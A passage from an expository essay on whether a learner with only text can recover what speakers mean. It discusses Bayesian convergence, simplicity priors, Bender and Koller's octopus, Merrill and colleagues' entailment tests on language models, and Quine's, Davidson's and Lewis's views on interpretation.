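It also never outputs a negative number. Later work has studied this narrowness. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, shows that for a large class of generators, covering the whole language without mistakes is as hard as identifying it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), by Kleinberg and Fan Wei, gives a method whose output always makes up a positive share of the true language. So a system's fluency is weak evidence that it has identified the language it produces. This research also treats a language as only a set of strings, so even a learner that identified it completely would have learned only which strings are allowed.

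### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

If the evidence cannot decide between two hypotheses, a learner might choose the simpler one, as the Solomonoff prior does automatically. This preference works well in many sciences, but there the competing hypotheses usually make different predictions, so later evidence can correct a bad choice. No evidence can correct a bad choice between observationally equivalent hypotheses.

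The imagery example shows how a simplicity prior can mislead. Most of the pairs that fit the text need two numbers, *a* and *b*. Two of them need only one, because either 12 per cent of people have imagery and all of them mention it, or everybody has it and 12 per cent mention it. If the second number takes ten bits to write down, the prior favours each of these over any particular pair in between by about 1,000 to 1, although there are so many pairs in between that together they can still keep a good share of the probability. But the two simplest hypotheses give the most extreme answers possible, they contradict each other, and neither is plausible. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that simplicity also doesn't separate what people want from how well they reason.

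Simplicity also depends on the programming language, which theorists call the *reference machine*. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. In a language that has a word for "grue" but not for "green", the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue is shorter than the hypothesis that they are all green.

The standard reply, that the choice of machine makes little difference in the long run, holds for predictions but not for the odds between equivalent hypotheses. A program for one machine can run on another with a translator of fixed length, so each machine's prior gives a positive probability to everything that the other's does, and by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem their predictions converge. But suppose the first of two equivalent hypotheses takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the second on one machine, and 20 more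 on another. One learner then starts at a million to one in favour of the first hypothesis and the other at a million to one against it. Because the hypotheses are equivalent, no amount of text changes either learner's odds.

### Neth's dilemma

No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior, which is another drawback. Finding the shortest program that produces a text would require knowing which programs will run forever without finishing it, and there is no general way to tell. The prior's defenders answer that people can use computable approximations. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the claim that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run.

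His argument builds on a construction by Hilary Putnam, which turns any computable prior into a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each digit in the sequence is the one to which the prior gives the lower probability, given the digits before it. That probability is never more than one half, so the prior gives the first twenty digits a probability of at most one in a million, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Yet a computer can generate the sequence by running the prior and reversing its predictions, so every computable prior gives zero probability to some sequence that a computer could produce.

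Two approximations to the Solomonoff prior may rule out different sequences. They then fail Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and shared evidence may even drive them to maximal disagreement. The defender has to choose between an uncomputable prior that guarantees convergence and a computable one that guarantees much less. One could object that the approximation is only a tool for reporting the probabilities of someone whose real prior is Solomonoff's, but Neth doubts that any physical reasoner could have an uncomputable prior.

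An ideal Bayesian learner has no limit on computation, so it can use the uncomputable prior. Neth's dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants to apply a guarantee about the ideal learner to a person or a machine.

### Must Bayesians be certain that they will succeed?

Diaconis and Freedman point out that, by Doob's theorem, a Bayesian "can be sure that the posterior will converge". Gordon Belot considers this a defect. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), he argues that under the convergence theorems, Bayesians must be certain that they will succeed, even in problems where failure is in one sense typical.

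Suppose a learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it will eventually consist only of 0s. The learner's prior gives some probability to every such sequence and the rest to fair coin tosses. After enough 0s in a row, the learner becomes 90 per cent confident that only 0s will follow. Now suppose that each time the learner becomes this confident, a 1 appears, followed by another run of 0s. The learner is wrong every time, and its opinion never settles on the truth. Sequences that mislead the learner forever are typical in the topological sense, because all the other sequences together form a "small" set. But the learner's prior gives the whole set of misleading sequences a probability of zero.

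Belot's critics have answered in two main ways. Adam Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), notes that the theorems depend on *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities on a list add up to the probability that one of them is true. Bayesians who require this only of finite lists can doubt that they will converge. Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), reject the topological measure of what is typical. By that measure, the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses typically never settles on a value, so anyone who used it as a guide to probability would have to expect this even of a fair coin.

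This second reply makes the topological argument look weak, but the learner's certainty is still conditional on its prior. Neither reply removes the doubt of a learner that has reason to think its prior leaves out the truth.

### When every hypothesis is false

Statisticians call it *misspecification* when none of the hypotheses a learner considers is true. The posterior probabilities still add up to 1, so they usually concentrate on whichever hypothesis best predicts the evidence. Suppose 14 per cent of writers mention imagery, but the learner considers only the possibilities of 10 and 20 per cent. After 10,000 writers, it will typically favour 10 per cent by more than a billion billion to one, but only because 20 per cent predicts the evidence even less well.

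Such a learner can predict worse than its hypotheses allow. Grünwald and Langford constructed a classification problem in which the Bayesian learner's error rate stays above the lowest rate its hypotheses can achieve, by a margin that never disappears however much data it receives. This can happen even if the hypotheses form a simple list.

A false assumption can also leave the predictions perfect. Imagine that 60 per cent of people have imagery and 20 per cent of those mention it, but the learner is certain that 40 per cent of people with imagery mention it. It will conclude that 30 per cent of people have imagery, and its confidence will grow with every text it reads. Both sets of figures predict that 12 per cent of people will mention imagery, so no text will reveal the mistake. Considering every computable source of text would not help, because the error is in the learner's assumption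 about how minds produce text, and the text is the same either way.

### What a learner can compute

Even when text fixes an answer, finding it may take too much computation. A *hash function* quickly turns any text into a string of fixed length, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. Suppose someone picks a random password of 20 letters and digits and publishes its 256-bit hash. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible passwords and vastly more possible hashes, so almost certainly only one password fits. The hash removes practically all of the 119 bits of uncertainty about the password, and an ideal Bayesian learner would identify it immediately. A computer that tried a trillion passwords a second would need about 22 million billion years to try them all.

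*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses hashes to argue that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone writing a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, can start with the texts and calculate the hashes. A reader would have to reverse the calculation to predict each text from the hash before it. By the same reasoning, a real system's failure to work out what a speaker was thinking does not prove that the information is missing from the speaker's words.

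The ideal learner's success is also weak evidence about real systems. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called gjm described a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, which at step N runs every program of up to N bits for N steps. gjm thought a version large enough to be useful would need more computing power than the observable universe could supply. Another reader, Nuño Sempere, disagreed and suggested that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people look up the rule behind a series of numbers, is a useful abridged version.

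The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that a predictor would become extremely capable in the limit, but he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence about systems that are nowhere near it. He compared it to playing rock paper scissors when you can see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would mean breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of the time is unimpressive, because random play does as well.

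Jan Kulveit argues that people and language models have limited resources, so they have to decide where effort will improve their predictions most. He divides a speaker's errors into systematic and random ones. A predictor can often anticipate systematic errors by reproducing the process that causes them, so that process is worth learning. Predicting random errors is more like predicting lottery numbers. He thinks a mind that could give "mongo" a 20 per cent chance would need so much data and computation that it belongs only in philosophical thought experiments.

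## Whether word meanings can be learned from text alone

A learner with only text must infer from it what the words mean. The convergence theorems are about predicting text, so they do not establish whether the learner can do this.

Someone who knows what English words conventionally mean can tell that "Tom sold Ann a boat" and "Ann bought a boat from Tom" mean the same thing, that anyone who has a cat has a pet, and which animals the word "cat" refers to. Text alone might be enough to learn some of these abilities but not others.

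### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known argument that word meanings cannot be learned from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

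In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only from the messages between two people, A and B, starts replying to A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it sends praise because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A is satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now fail, because useful advice depends on knowing what the words refer to in the world.

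The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.
2. A learner that has only text receives only the words.
3. Words alone do not contain enough information to reveal that relation.
4. So a learner that has only text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller hold that text reveals neither the relation between an expression and the intentions speakers can use it to convey, nor the relation between an expression and its conventional meaning. On their account, conventional meaning must at least provide a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

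The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the story illustrates but does not prove. In Bayesian terms, the premise is that rival hypotheses about what words mean give the text the same probability, but many rivals do not. If the octopus took "rope" for a kind of food, it could not explain why the islanders keep tying things with rope and never eat any. This test works only if the octopus already partly understands "tie" and "eat", so the hard hypotheses to rule out are those that reinterpret many words at once.

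The story also combines two abilities, picking out a coconut and writing a useful reply. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to lack both. They sent the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction about replies has not held up well. They are not a clean test of learning from text alone, because many of them have also learned from images and people's ratings. The chatbots' replies also don't show that a learner with only text could pick out a coconut.

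### Traces of meaning in the words

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object that critics of language models treat "understanding" as a single thing. If a person carrying heavy boxes calls out "door!", a bystander might show understanding by using the word correctly in a sentence, by pointing at the door or by opening it. Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that a model with only text could not recognise a bear. But they doubt that the octopus would have nothing useful to write about bears and sticks if it had instead spent twenty years reading everything that passed through a transatlantic internet cable.

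Their main argument is against premise 3. If meanings affect which words people use, a learner can observe those effects and learn them. They argue that such effects must exist, since otherwise people could not communicate.

The first part of this is right, but it is possible to learn an effect without identifying its cause, as the two soup models illustrate. The second part claims too much, because communication requires only that words and context together convey the meaning, as they do when the builder shouts "Slab!"

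Sahlgren and Carlsson have therefore shown that Bender and Koller did not prove their case, but they have not shown that text is enough. Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues were similarly cautious in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They found it far from obvious that foundation models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not. Further progress requires asking which differences in meaning would change the text people write.

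### What assertions can teach

Programmers often include tests in their code, such as "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error if x is not 3. Because programmers expect their tests to pass, someone who read enough of them could learn the values of many expressions without running a program. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide a similar clue that two phrases refer to the same thing.

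In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could possibly get from such clues. Their learner can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" It uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then has to determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there. If it is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language. The same learning method has to work for every language in a given class, because the learner isn't told in advance which one it faces.

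Such a method exists if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Consider a language of whole numbers and plus signs. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle about each one until it finds a string with the same value, which is "8". It represents "2+6" by the position of "8" in the list. For "5+3" it also stops at "8", so the second program can compare the positions to determine that the two expressions are equal. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the original expression.

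This learner has learned every equality in the language, but it represents eight only as a position in a list of strings. It would have built the same representations if the numerals had stood for distances along a road and the plus sign for walking further.

In most languages, the value of an expression can depend on context, as with variables in a program and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of such languages that no learner can emulate. Each language has a secret number, which may be infinite, and its programs test whether some stated number n is less than the secret number. The learner must be able to tell, for every n, whether the test has the same value as "True", but it can ask an oracle about only finitely many values of n. Suppose the secret number is infinite and the largest n the learner asks about is a million. The oracle always answers "same", as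 it would if the secret number were 1,000,001. The learner therefore builds the same representations in both cases, and in one of them the representations must be wrong for larger values of n. An English version contrasts "There is a number. Five is less than it." with "There is a number. Zero equals one."

The languages in this proof are not observationally equivalent, because one more question, about 1,000,001, would tell them apart. The learner fails because it must be right about every context after a finite number of questions. If no program mentioned a number above a million, about twenty questions would be enough. An ideal Bayesian learner with unlimited evidence also does much better than the theorem suggests. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the secret number being infinite, 1/4 to it being 1, 1/8 to it being 2 and so on. Once it learns that the number is greater than 10,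 the probability it assigns to infinity is 99.9 per cent, and this keeps rising with further evidence. It can never be certain, just as Gold's learner can never find out whether a language of numbers has a floor.

Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code because what a phrase like "the dog" refers to depends on the world as well as on the surrounding text. They do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages.

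In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues consider text by many authors with different beliefs, where the oracle reports only whether any author would call two sentences equivalent. If one author rejects both sentences, that author treats them as equivalent. A second author may also reject both, or may accept one of them, the disputed sentence. The oracle answers "yes" in either case, so the learner cannot tell whether anyone accepts the disputed sentence. Merrill and colleagues conclude that even unlimited assertions would leave such meanings unsettled. But their proof covers only the question about that one pair. If the language also contains a sentence that everyone accepts, such as "zero equals zero", the learner can ask whether any author treats the disputed sentence as equivalent to it. The answer will be "yes" only if the second author accepts the disputed sentence. A learner that keeps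 track of who is writing, as Andreas's network did, would have further evidence.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, derived a way to detect entailment from the probabilities of texts alone. It relies on an assumption taken from Grice, that speakers say what they believe and avoid telling listeners what they already know.

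Their speakers choose each sentence with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information − cost)

The information in a sentence is the logarithm of the factor by which it raises the listener's probability for what the speaker actually believes, given everything said so far. The cost is higher for longer or more complex sentences, and α is the speaker's rationality, as in the Rational Speech Act model. A speaker can also stop, which conveys nothing. Merrill and colleagues argue that x entails y if and only if

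p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

The left side measures how readily speakers say y after x, compared with stopping. The right side measures how readily they repeat y, which adds no information. If the two sides are equal, y adds no information after x either, so x must already have implied it.

Suppose that half of all people have a cat, half have a dog, the two are independent, and nobody has any other pet. People can say "I have a cat", "I have a dog" or "I have a pet", or they can stop. Suppose also that α is 2, and that a penalty divides the weight of each sentence by 10 but leaves the weight of stopping unchanged.

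After "I have a cat", the sentence "I have a pet" tells the listener nothing new, so it is one tenth as probable as stopping. The same is true of repeating "I have a pet", so the two sides are equal. Cat owners without a dog never say "I have a dog". For those with a dog, saying it doubles the probability the listener gives to the truth. When α is 2, that doubling multiplies the one tenth by 4, so they say it 0.4 times as often as they stop. Over both groups, the ratio is 0.15 rather than 0.1.

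| First sentence | Second sentence | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | I have a pet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| I have a cat | I have a dog | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| I have a pet | I have a cat | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, so it is zero when the sides are equal. A learner with these probabilities could work out that having a cat entails having a pet and that the reverse does not hold, even if it had never seen an animal. It would need to know beforehand that speakers choose their sentences in this way.

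The test is less reliable than the "if and only if" suggests, because entailed sentences always pass but others can too. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports, as a correction, that a second sentence that nearly contradicts the first can also score zero. The pet example shows that the problem is wider. If a sentence's cost divides its weight by 2 instead of 10, the left side for "I have a cat. I have a dog." is 0.496 and the right side is 0.5. With a slightly larger divisor, the people who never say the second sentence exactly offset those who are eager to say it. The two sides are then equal, although having a cat doesn't imply anything about having a dog.

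Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also estimated how much text a learner would need if it found the probabilities by counting. Because longer sentences are rarer, they estimated that each extra word multiplies the amount by 21. For four-word sentences, the learner would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. For ten-word sentences, it would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much. The score could still be off by up to 1, which is more than the gap between the pet and dog examples. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take 25 times as much text.

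An ideal learner can use what it learns from some sentences to predict others, so it does not have to rely on counting. Merrill and colleagues tried a simple version of this on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances. Their model, which predicted each utterance from the previous two, distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did. They doubted that the neural language models of the time would do as well with English. The test depends on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice, and such repetition is so rare that estimating its probability badly has little effect on a model's overall accuracy.

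The same paper proves a more general theorem that makes no assumption about speakers' motives. A relation such as entailment can be inferred from the probabilities of texts if and only if any two assignments of meanings that disagree about the relation also give some text different probabilities. This condition is called identifiability. Merrill and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that meaning influences what people say, and infer that an ideal model encodes all such relations. But identifiability is a much stronger condition, because it requires every relevant difference in meaning to change the probability of some text. It also holds the speaker model fixed while the meanings vary, whereas a learner that has only text must work out both.

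### The test on real language models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test to English, using probabilities from six families of language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Most of these models, now several generations old, learned from text alone, so they suit the question better than many newer systems. The sentence pairs came from collections in which people had judged whether one sentence entails the other. The largest collection had 392,702 pairs.

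The scores separated the entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better generally separated them better too. When the researchers tracked one model through its training, its performance on three collections rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. This was better than the 2022 paper had expected of neural networks. But in the real models the entailed pairs had the higher scores, while according to the theory they should have the lower ones, because speakers avoid saying what they have already implied.

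The pattern was broadly the same without contradictions, so they do not explain the reversal. The reversed direction worked better for passives and for words like "all" and "some", but the original direction worked better for "I saw James" followed by "I saw James or Olivia" and, mostly, for sentences about numbers.

Merrill and colleagues then looked for redundancy in real text by taking runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews and counting how often the first five entailed the sixth. After checking the cases by hand, they found rates from 0.24 per cent, in Wikipedia, to 1.88 per cent, in one collection of news articles. If a speaker who avoided redundancy always had an equally long alternative that conveyed 14.4 bits of new information, they should produce the entailed sentence at most about once in 22,000 times. The observed rates are at least fifty times as high.

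About 44 per cent of the redundant sentences repeated something for emphasis or clarity. For example, a reviewer who complained about a lemon in a beer added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. Repetition makes sense if listeners sometimes miss things, so the researchers derived a new test that assumes speakers allow for this, but it too worked only in reverse.

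Explanations are a more promising account. After a detailed argument, the conclusion is easy to take in, so it costs less to say. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which x lowers the cost of y. The score then becomes

score = original score + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

Entailed pairs can score higher than the rest if sentences that entail y also tend to make y much easier to process. This account predicts that irrelevant material will lower the score. Adding "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France" did lower it in the largest models, but results from the smaller ones were mixed. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to explain why some constructions follow the original direction. They also acknowledge that the models may misestimate the probabilities, in which case the reversal would not be a fact about human text. For instance, networks of this type are prone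 to copying, which could inflate the probability of a repeated sentence.

The experiment supports the idea that text contains evidence of entailment, but interpreting that evidence depends heavily on the speaker model. A learner that was certain people avoid redundancy would read the probabilities the wrong way round and mistake many entailed sentences for new information. The researchers discovered the mistake by comparing the scores with people's judgements of entailment. Without such judgements, a high probability of y after x could mean either that people like to spell out what they have implied or that y is new information.

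This problem is less hopeless than that of the two soup models, because text contains other clues. Writers introduce conclusions with "so" and restatements with "in other words", and textbooks explain which inferences are valid. A learner unsure about redundancy could use these clues to choose between speaker models. Whether they are enough to identify the right model is an open question that neither the theorem nor the experiment resolves.

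### Having words that refer

Entailment and equivalence are relations between sentences, so a learner could master them without knowing what any word stands for. Stevan Harnad named this the *symbol grounding problem* and illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the related worry that an ungrounded system's representations mean something only to an outside interpreter.

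A person can use a word to refer to something without knowing what it refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. The only thing many people believe about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually discovered first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

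Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that a model's training text contains more than bare shapes, because its words have a history of use that already connects them with things. If the model's use of "Peano" continues that history, its word refers to Peano too. This challenges Bender and Koller's second premise, since the islanders' words have such a history even though the octopus cannot see it. In Putnam's contrasting example, an ant crawling on sand happens to trace a picture of Winston Churchill. The ant's line does not refer to Churchill, because nothing connects it with him.

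It is hard to say what someone must do to continue the chain of uses that links a name to its bearer. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that language models belong to the community of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, and on that view we first need to know whether a language model has any.

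In *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024), Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reply that the argument holds for a narrow class of expressions, most clearly proper names, but warn against extending it to language in general. The restriction matters because much of language does not work like a name. No chain of use connects "or" to an object, and to understand the word, a learner has to know what follows from sentences that contain it. For such words, the entailment test is more relevant than the history of their use.

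If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a system trained only on text can use words that refer, contrary to what Bender and Koller thought. But this gives little support to the claim that Bayesian updating recovers meaning. A word's history connects it to the world regardless of what the learner infers, so someone who has read the name "Peano" once can use it to refer to him just as well as someone who has read it a thousand times. Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns only from text, could likewise have a word that refers to coconuts without being able to identify one.

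Knowing what a word refers to comes in degrees, and a learner can get some of this knowledge from text. It can learn that Peano was an Italian mathematician born in 1858, and that a coconut is a large fruit with a hard brown shell. These descriptions connect words with other words, so they help the learner find a coconut only if it can already recognise some of what they mention, such as brown or hard things. A person who has read about coconuts but never seen one would probably recognise the first one they came across, by relying on experience of colours, shapes and textures that the octopus does not have. W. V. Quine argued that even watching speakers point at things would leave some questions of reference open.

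## Whether there is always a fact about what was meant

Ann either likes the soup or she doesn't, even if her host cannot tell which. Quine thought that many questions about meaning have no fact to settle them. On his view, two conflicting translations of a speaker's words can fit all possible evidence, and nothing about the speaker or the world makes either the right one.

The soup case is an example of underdetermination, whereas Quine describes indeterminacy. A learner that gives the wrong soup model a probability of 0.9 is wrong about the guests, even if no text will ever reveal the error. If two translations are equally correct, a learner that gives one of them 0.9 has missed no fact about the speaker, but it wrongly treats the choice between them as a question of fact, like someone who is 90 per cent sure that a room's temperature is really in Celsius rather than Fahrenheit.

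### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated, a situation he called *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. Her evidence includes everything the speaker would accept or reject in any situation, and because she also sees the rabbit, she has far more evidence than text alone would give her.

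A second linguist translates the same remark as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Part of a rabbit is in view whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker's answers fit both translations. One test is to point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" suggests that the word stands for the whole animal, provided the linguist has already translated the speaker's phrase as "is the same as". If the phrase instead means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker should also say "yes" when talking about parts. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine's view that further reinterpretations can always account for the answers.

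These repairs make the second translation more complicated, so a learner with a simplicity prior would strongly favour "rabbit". Quine would have chosen "rabbit" too. He advised linguists to assume that speakers see the world much as linguists do, since this makes conversation easier. But he regarded this as practical advice, which could not show that one translation was correct.

### Three guests and their names

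A more systematic argument doesn't require finding odd translations one at a time. Suppose people talk only about three dinner guests, Ann, Ben and Cleo. Ann and Ben are pleased, but Cleo is not. Ann thanked Cleo, and nobody else thanked anyone. The table compares the usual interpretation of the guests' words with one that shifts every name to another guest and adjusts the other words to match.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
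|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ann |
| "is pleased" | True of Ann and Ben | True of Ben and Cleo |
| "thanked" | True of Ann towards Cleo | True of Ben towards Ann |

"Ann is pleased" is true on both interpretations. On the shifted one, "Ann" refers to Ben, and "is pleased" is true of him. "Cleo is pleased" is false on both, and "Ann thanked Cleo" is true on both. "Exactly two guests are pleased" is also true on both, because the shift doesn't change how many people a word applies to. Every other sentence the guests can build from these words also keeps its truth value.

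The shift still works if the facts change. Let the shifted "is pleased" apply to Ben whenever Ann is pleased, to Cleo whenever Ben is, and to Ann whenever Cleo is. "Ann is pleased" is then true on the shifted interpretation exactly when Ann is pleased. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes such a "permuted variant" as crazy-seeming but notes that it gives every sentence the same truth conditions. Someone who watched the guests all evening would therefore be no better able to rule it out than someone who read a transcript. Three objects allow six interpretations of this kind, including the usual one, and ten objects allow more than 3.6 million.

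Hilary Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* goes further than the shift, which keeps true sentences true. Putnam takes any consistent theory and finds an interpretation that makes it true, provided the world contains enough objects. For example, if a theory says that Ann and Ben are pleased and Cleo is not, an interpretation can make it true using any three stones. Each name refers to a different stone, and "is pleased" applies only to the stones named Ann and Ben. As David Lewis explains in *Putnam's paradox*, Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory that passes every possible test might be false.

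One could reply that "Ann" refers to Ann because she caused people to use the name. Putnam answers that this only adds more words to the theory, and those words need interpreting too. Among the guests, the sentence "The word 'Ann' refers to Ann" stays true if the interpretation of "refers to" shifts along with everything else. But a causal connection is different from a sentence that describes one. If the connection itself makes a name refer, the shifted interpretation is wrong, whatever it assigns to the word "cause". This reply depends on a premise about what reference is, which more observation of the guests would not supply.

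The permutation argument casts more doubt on what words mean than on what sentences mean. If "Ann is pleased" has the same truth conditions on every permuted interpretation, a learner can know exactly what a speaker has claimed without settling what each word refers to.

### Is it only ordinary underdetermination?

Quine's second argument does raise doubts about the meaning of whole sentences. Suppose two scientific theories are empirically equivalent, and two linguists both accept the first. One linguist translates a speaker's remarks so that the speaker also believes the first theory. The other translates them so that the speaker believes the second, which both linguists think is bizarre. Quine argued that both translations fit everything the speaker would ever say or do, although some of the speaker's sentences may be true on one translation and false on the other.

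Noam Chomsky objected that the same thing happens in any science. Evidence never singles out one theory of the physical world, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed a difference between the two cases. Once we accept a physical theory, it settles the physical facts, but translation remains indeterminate, and Quine wrote that this indeterminacy "withstands even ... the whole truth about nature".

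The reply depends on three premises. The first is that physical facts fix every other fact, so that a question they leave open has no answer. The second is that the only physical facts that bear on meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave. The third is that those dispositions fit more than one translation. The second premise is the weakest, because brains are physical too. If two people would accept "gavagai" in all the same situations, but one person's brain tracked whole animals and the other's tracked only parts, there would be a physical difference that their behaviour did not show. Chomsky would then be right that the linguist had missed a fact. (A brain scan alone would not rule out the shifted guests, since somebody would still have to say which connection between a brain and a person counts as reference.)

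The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two other objections. Robert Kirk argues that the argument about theories either assumes the result about rabbits or fails to reach its conclusion. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock point out that if Quine is right, a speaker's words have no definite meaning even for the speaker, which they find unacceptable. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes a middle position, that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high.

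### Charity as a guess or as a definition

Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter a little more evidence than Quine did. Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and when, but does not at first know what they mean. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so each observation depends on two unknowns, as in the imagery example.

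Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter takes the speaker's beliefs to be mostly right and coherent by the interpreter's own standards. The aim, in a phrase quoted by Lewis (1974) in *Radical Interpretation*, is to find the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". If a speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near her, the interpreter assumes that she has noticed the rain and concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. Charity allows for some errors, because a speaker sometimes makes more sense if she is wrong about something.

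Charity does not always produce a single interpretation. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or she may mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could adopt either interpretation if he kept to it. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude from this that there are no facts about meaning. He compared the two interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which are different ways of recording the same temperature.

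Charity might be a prior. From experience with other people, an interpreter might give a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the woman learned the word "blue" in an unusual way and 0.1 to the hypothesis that she is mistaken about emeralds. The more probable hypothesis could still be false, so it would be worth asking whether she thinks emeralds are the colour of grass or of the sky. Alternatively, charity might be part of what it is to have beliefs and to mean things. In that case, once an interpretation satisfies charity and everything else that bears on meaning, there is nothing more to find out about what she means.

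McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues against the second view. If nobody could have beliefs unless an interpreter could interpret most of them as true, then doubts about whether the external world is as we think it is, or whether other people have minds, could not arise. McGinn considers this absurd. His argument works best against a version of charity that guarantees mostly true beliefs. It is weaker against a version that requires only intelligible beliefs, because someone whose senses have always deceived them could have beliefs that are intelligible but mostly false.

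### Lewis's constraints

Lewis asked what an imaginary man called Karl believes, wants and means, given every physical fact about him, including the state of his brain and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer. The last column of the table shows which people an interpreter would misdescribe by using each constraint only as a prior.

| Constraint | What it requires | Whom it could misdescribe |
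|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have in his place, with his evidence | Someone whose upbringing taught them to generalise hastily |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | A compulsive thief |
| Truthfulness | He and those he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other | A habitual liar |
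| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences | Someone whose usage follows no simple rule |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally matches what he believes | Someone who habitually hides their opinions |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours | Nobody, if the translation is right |

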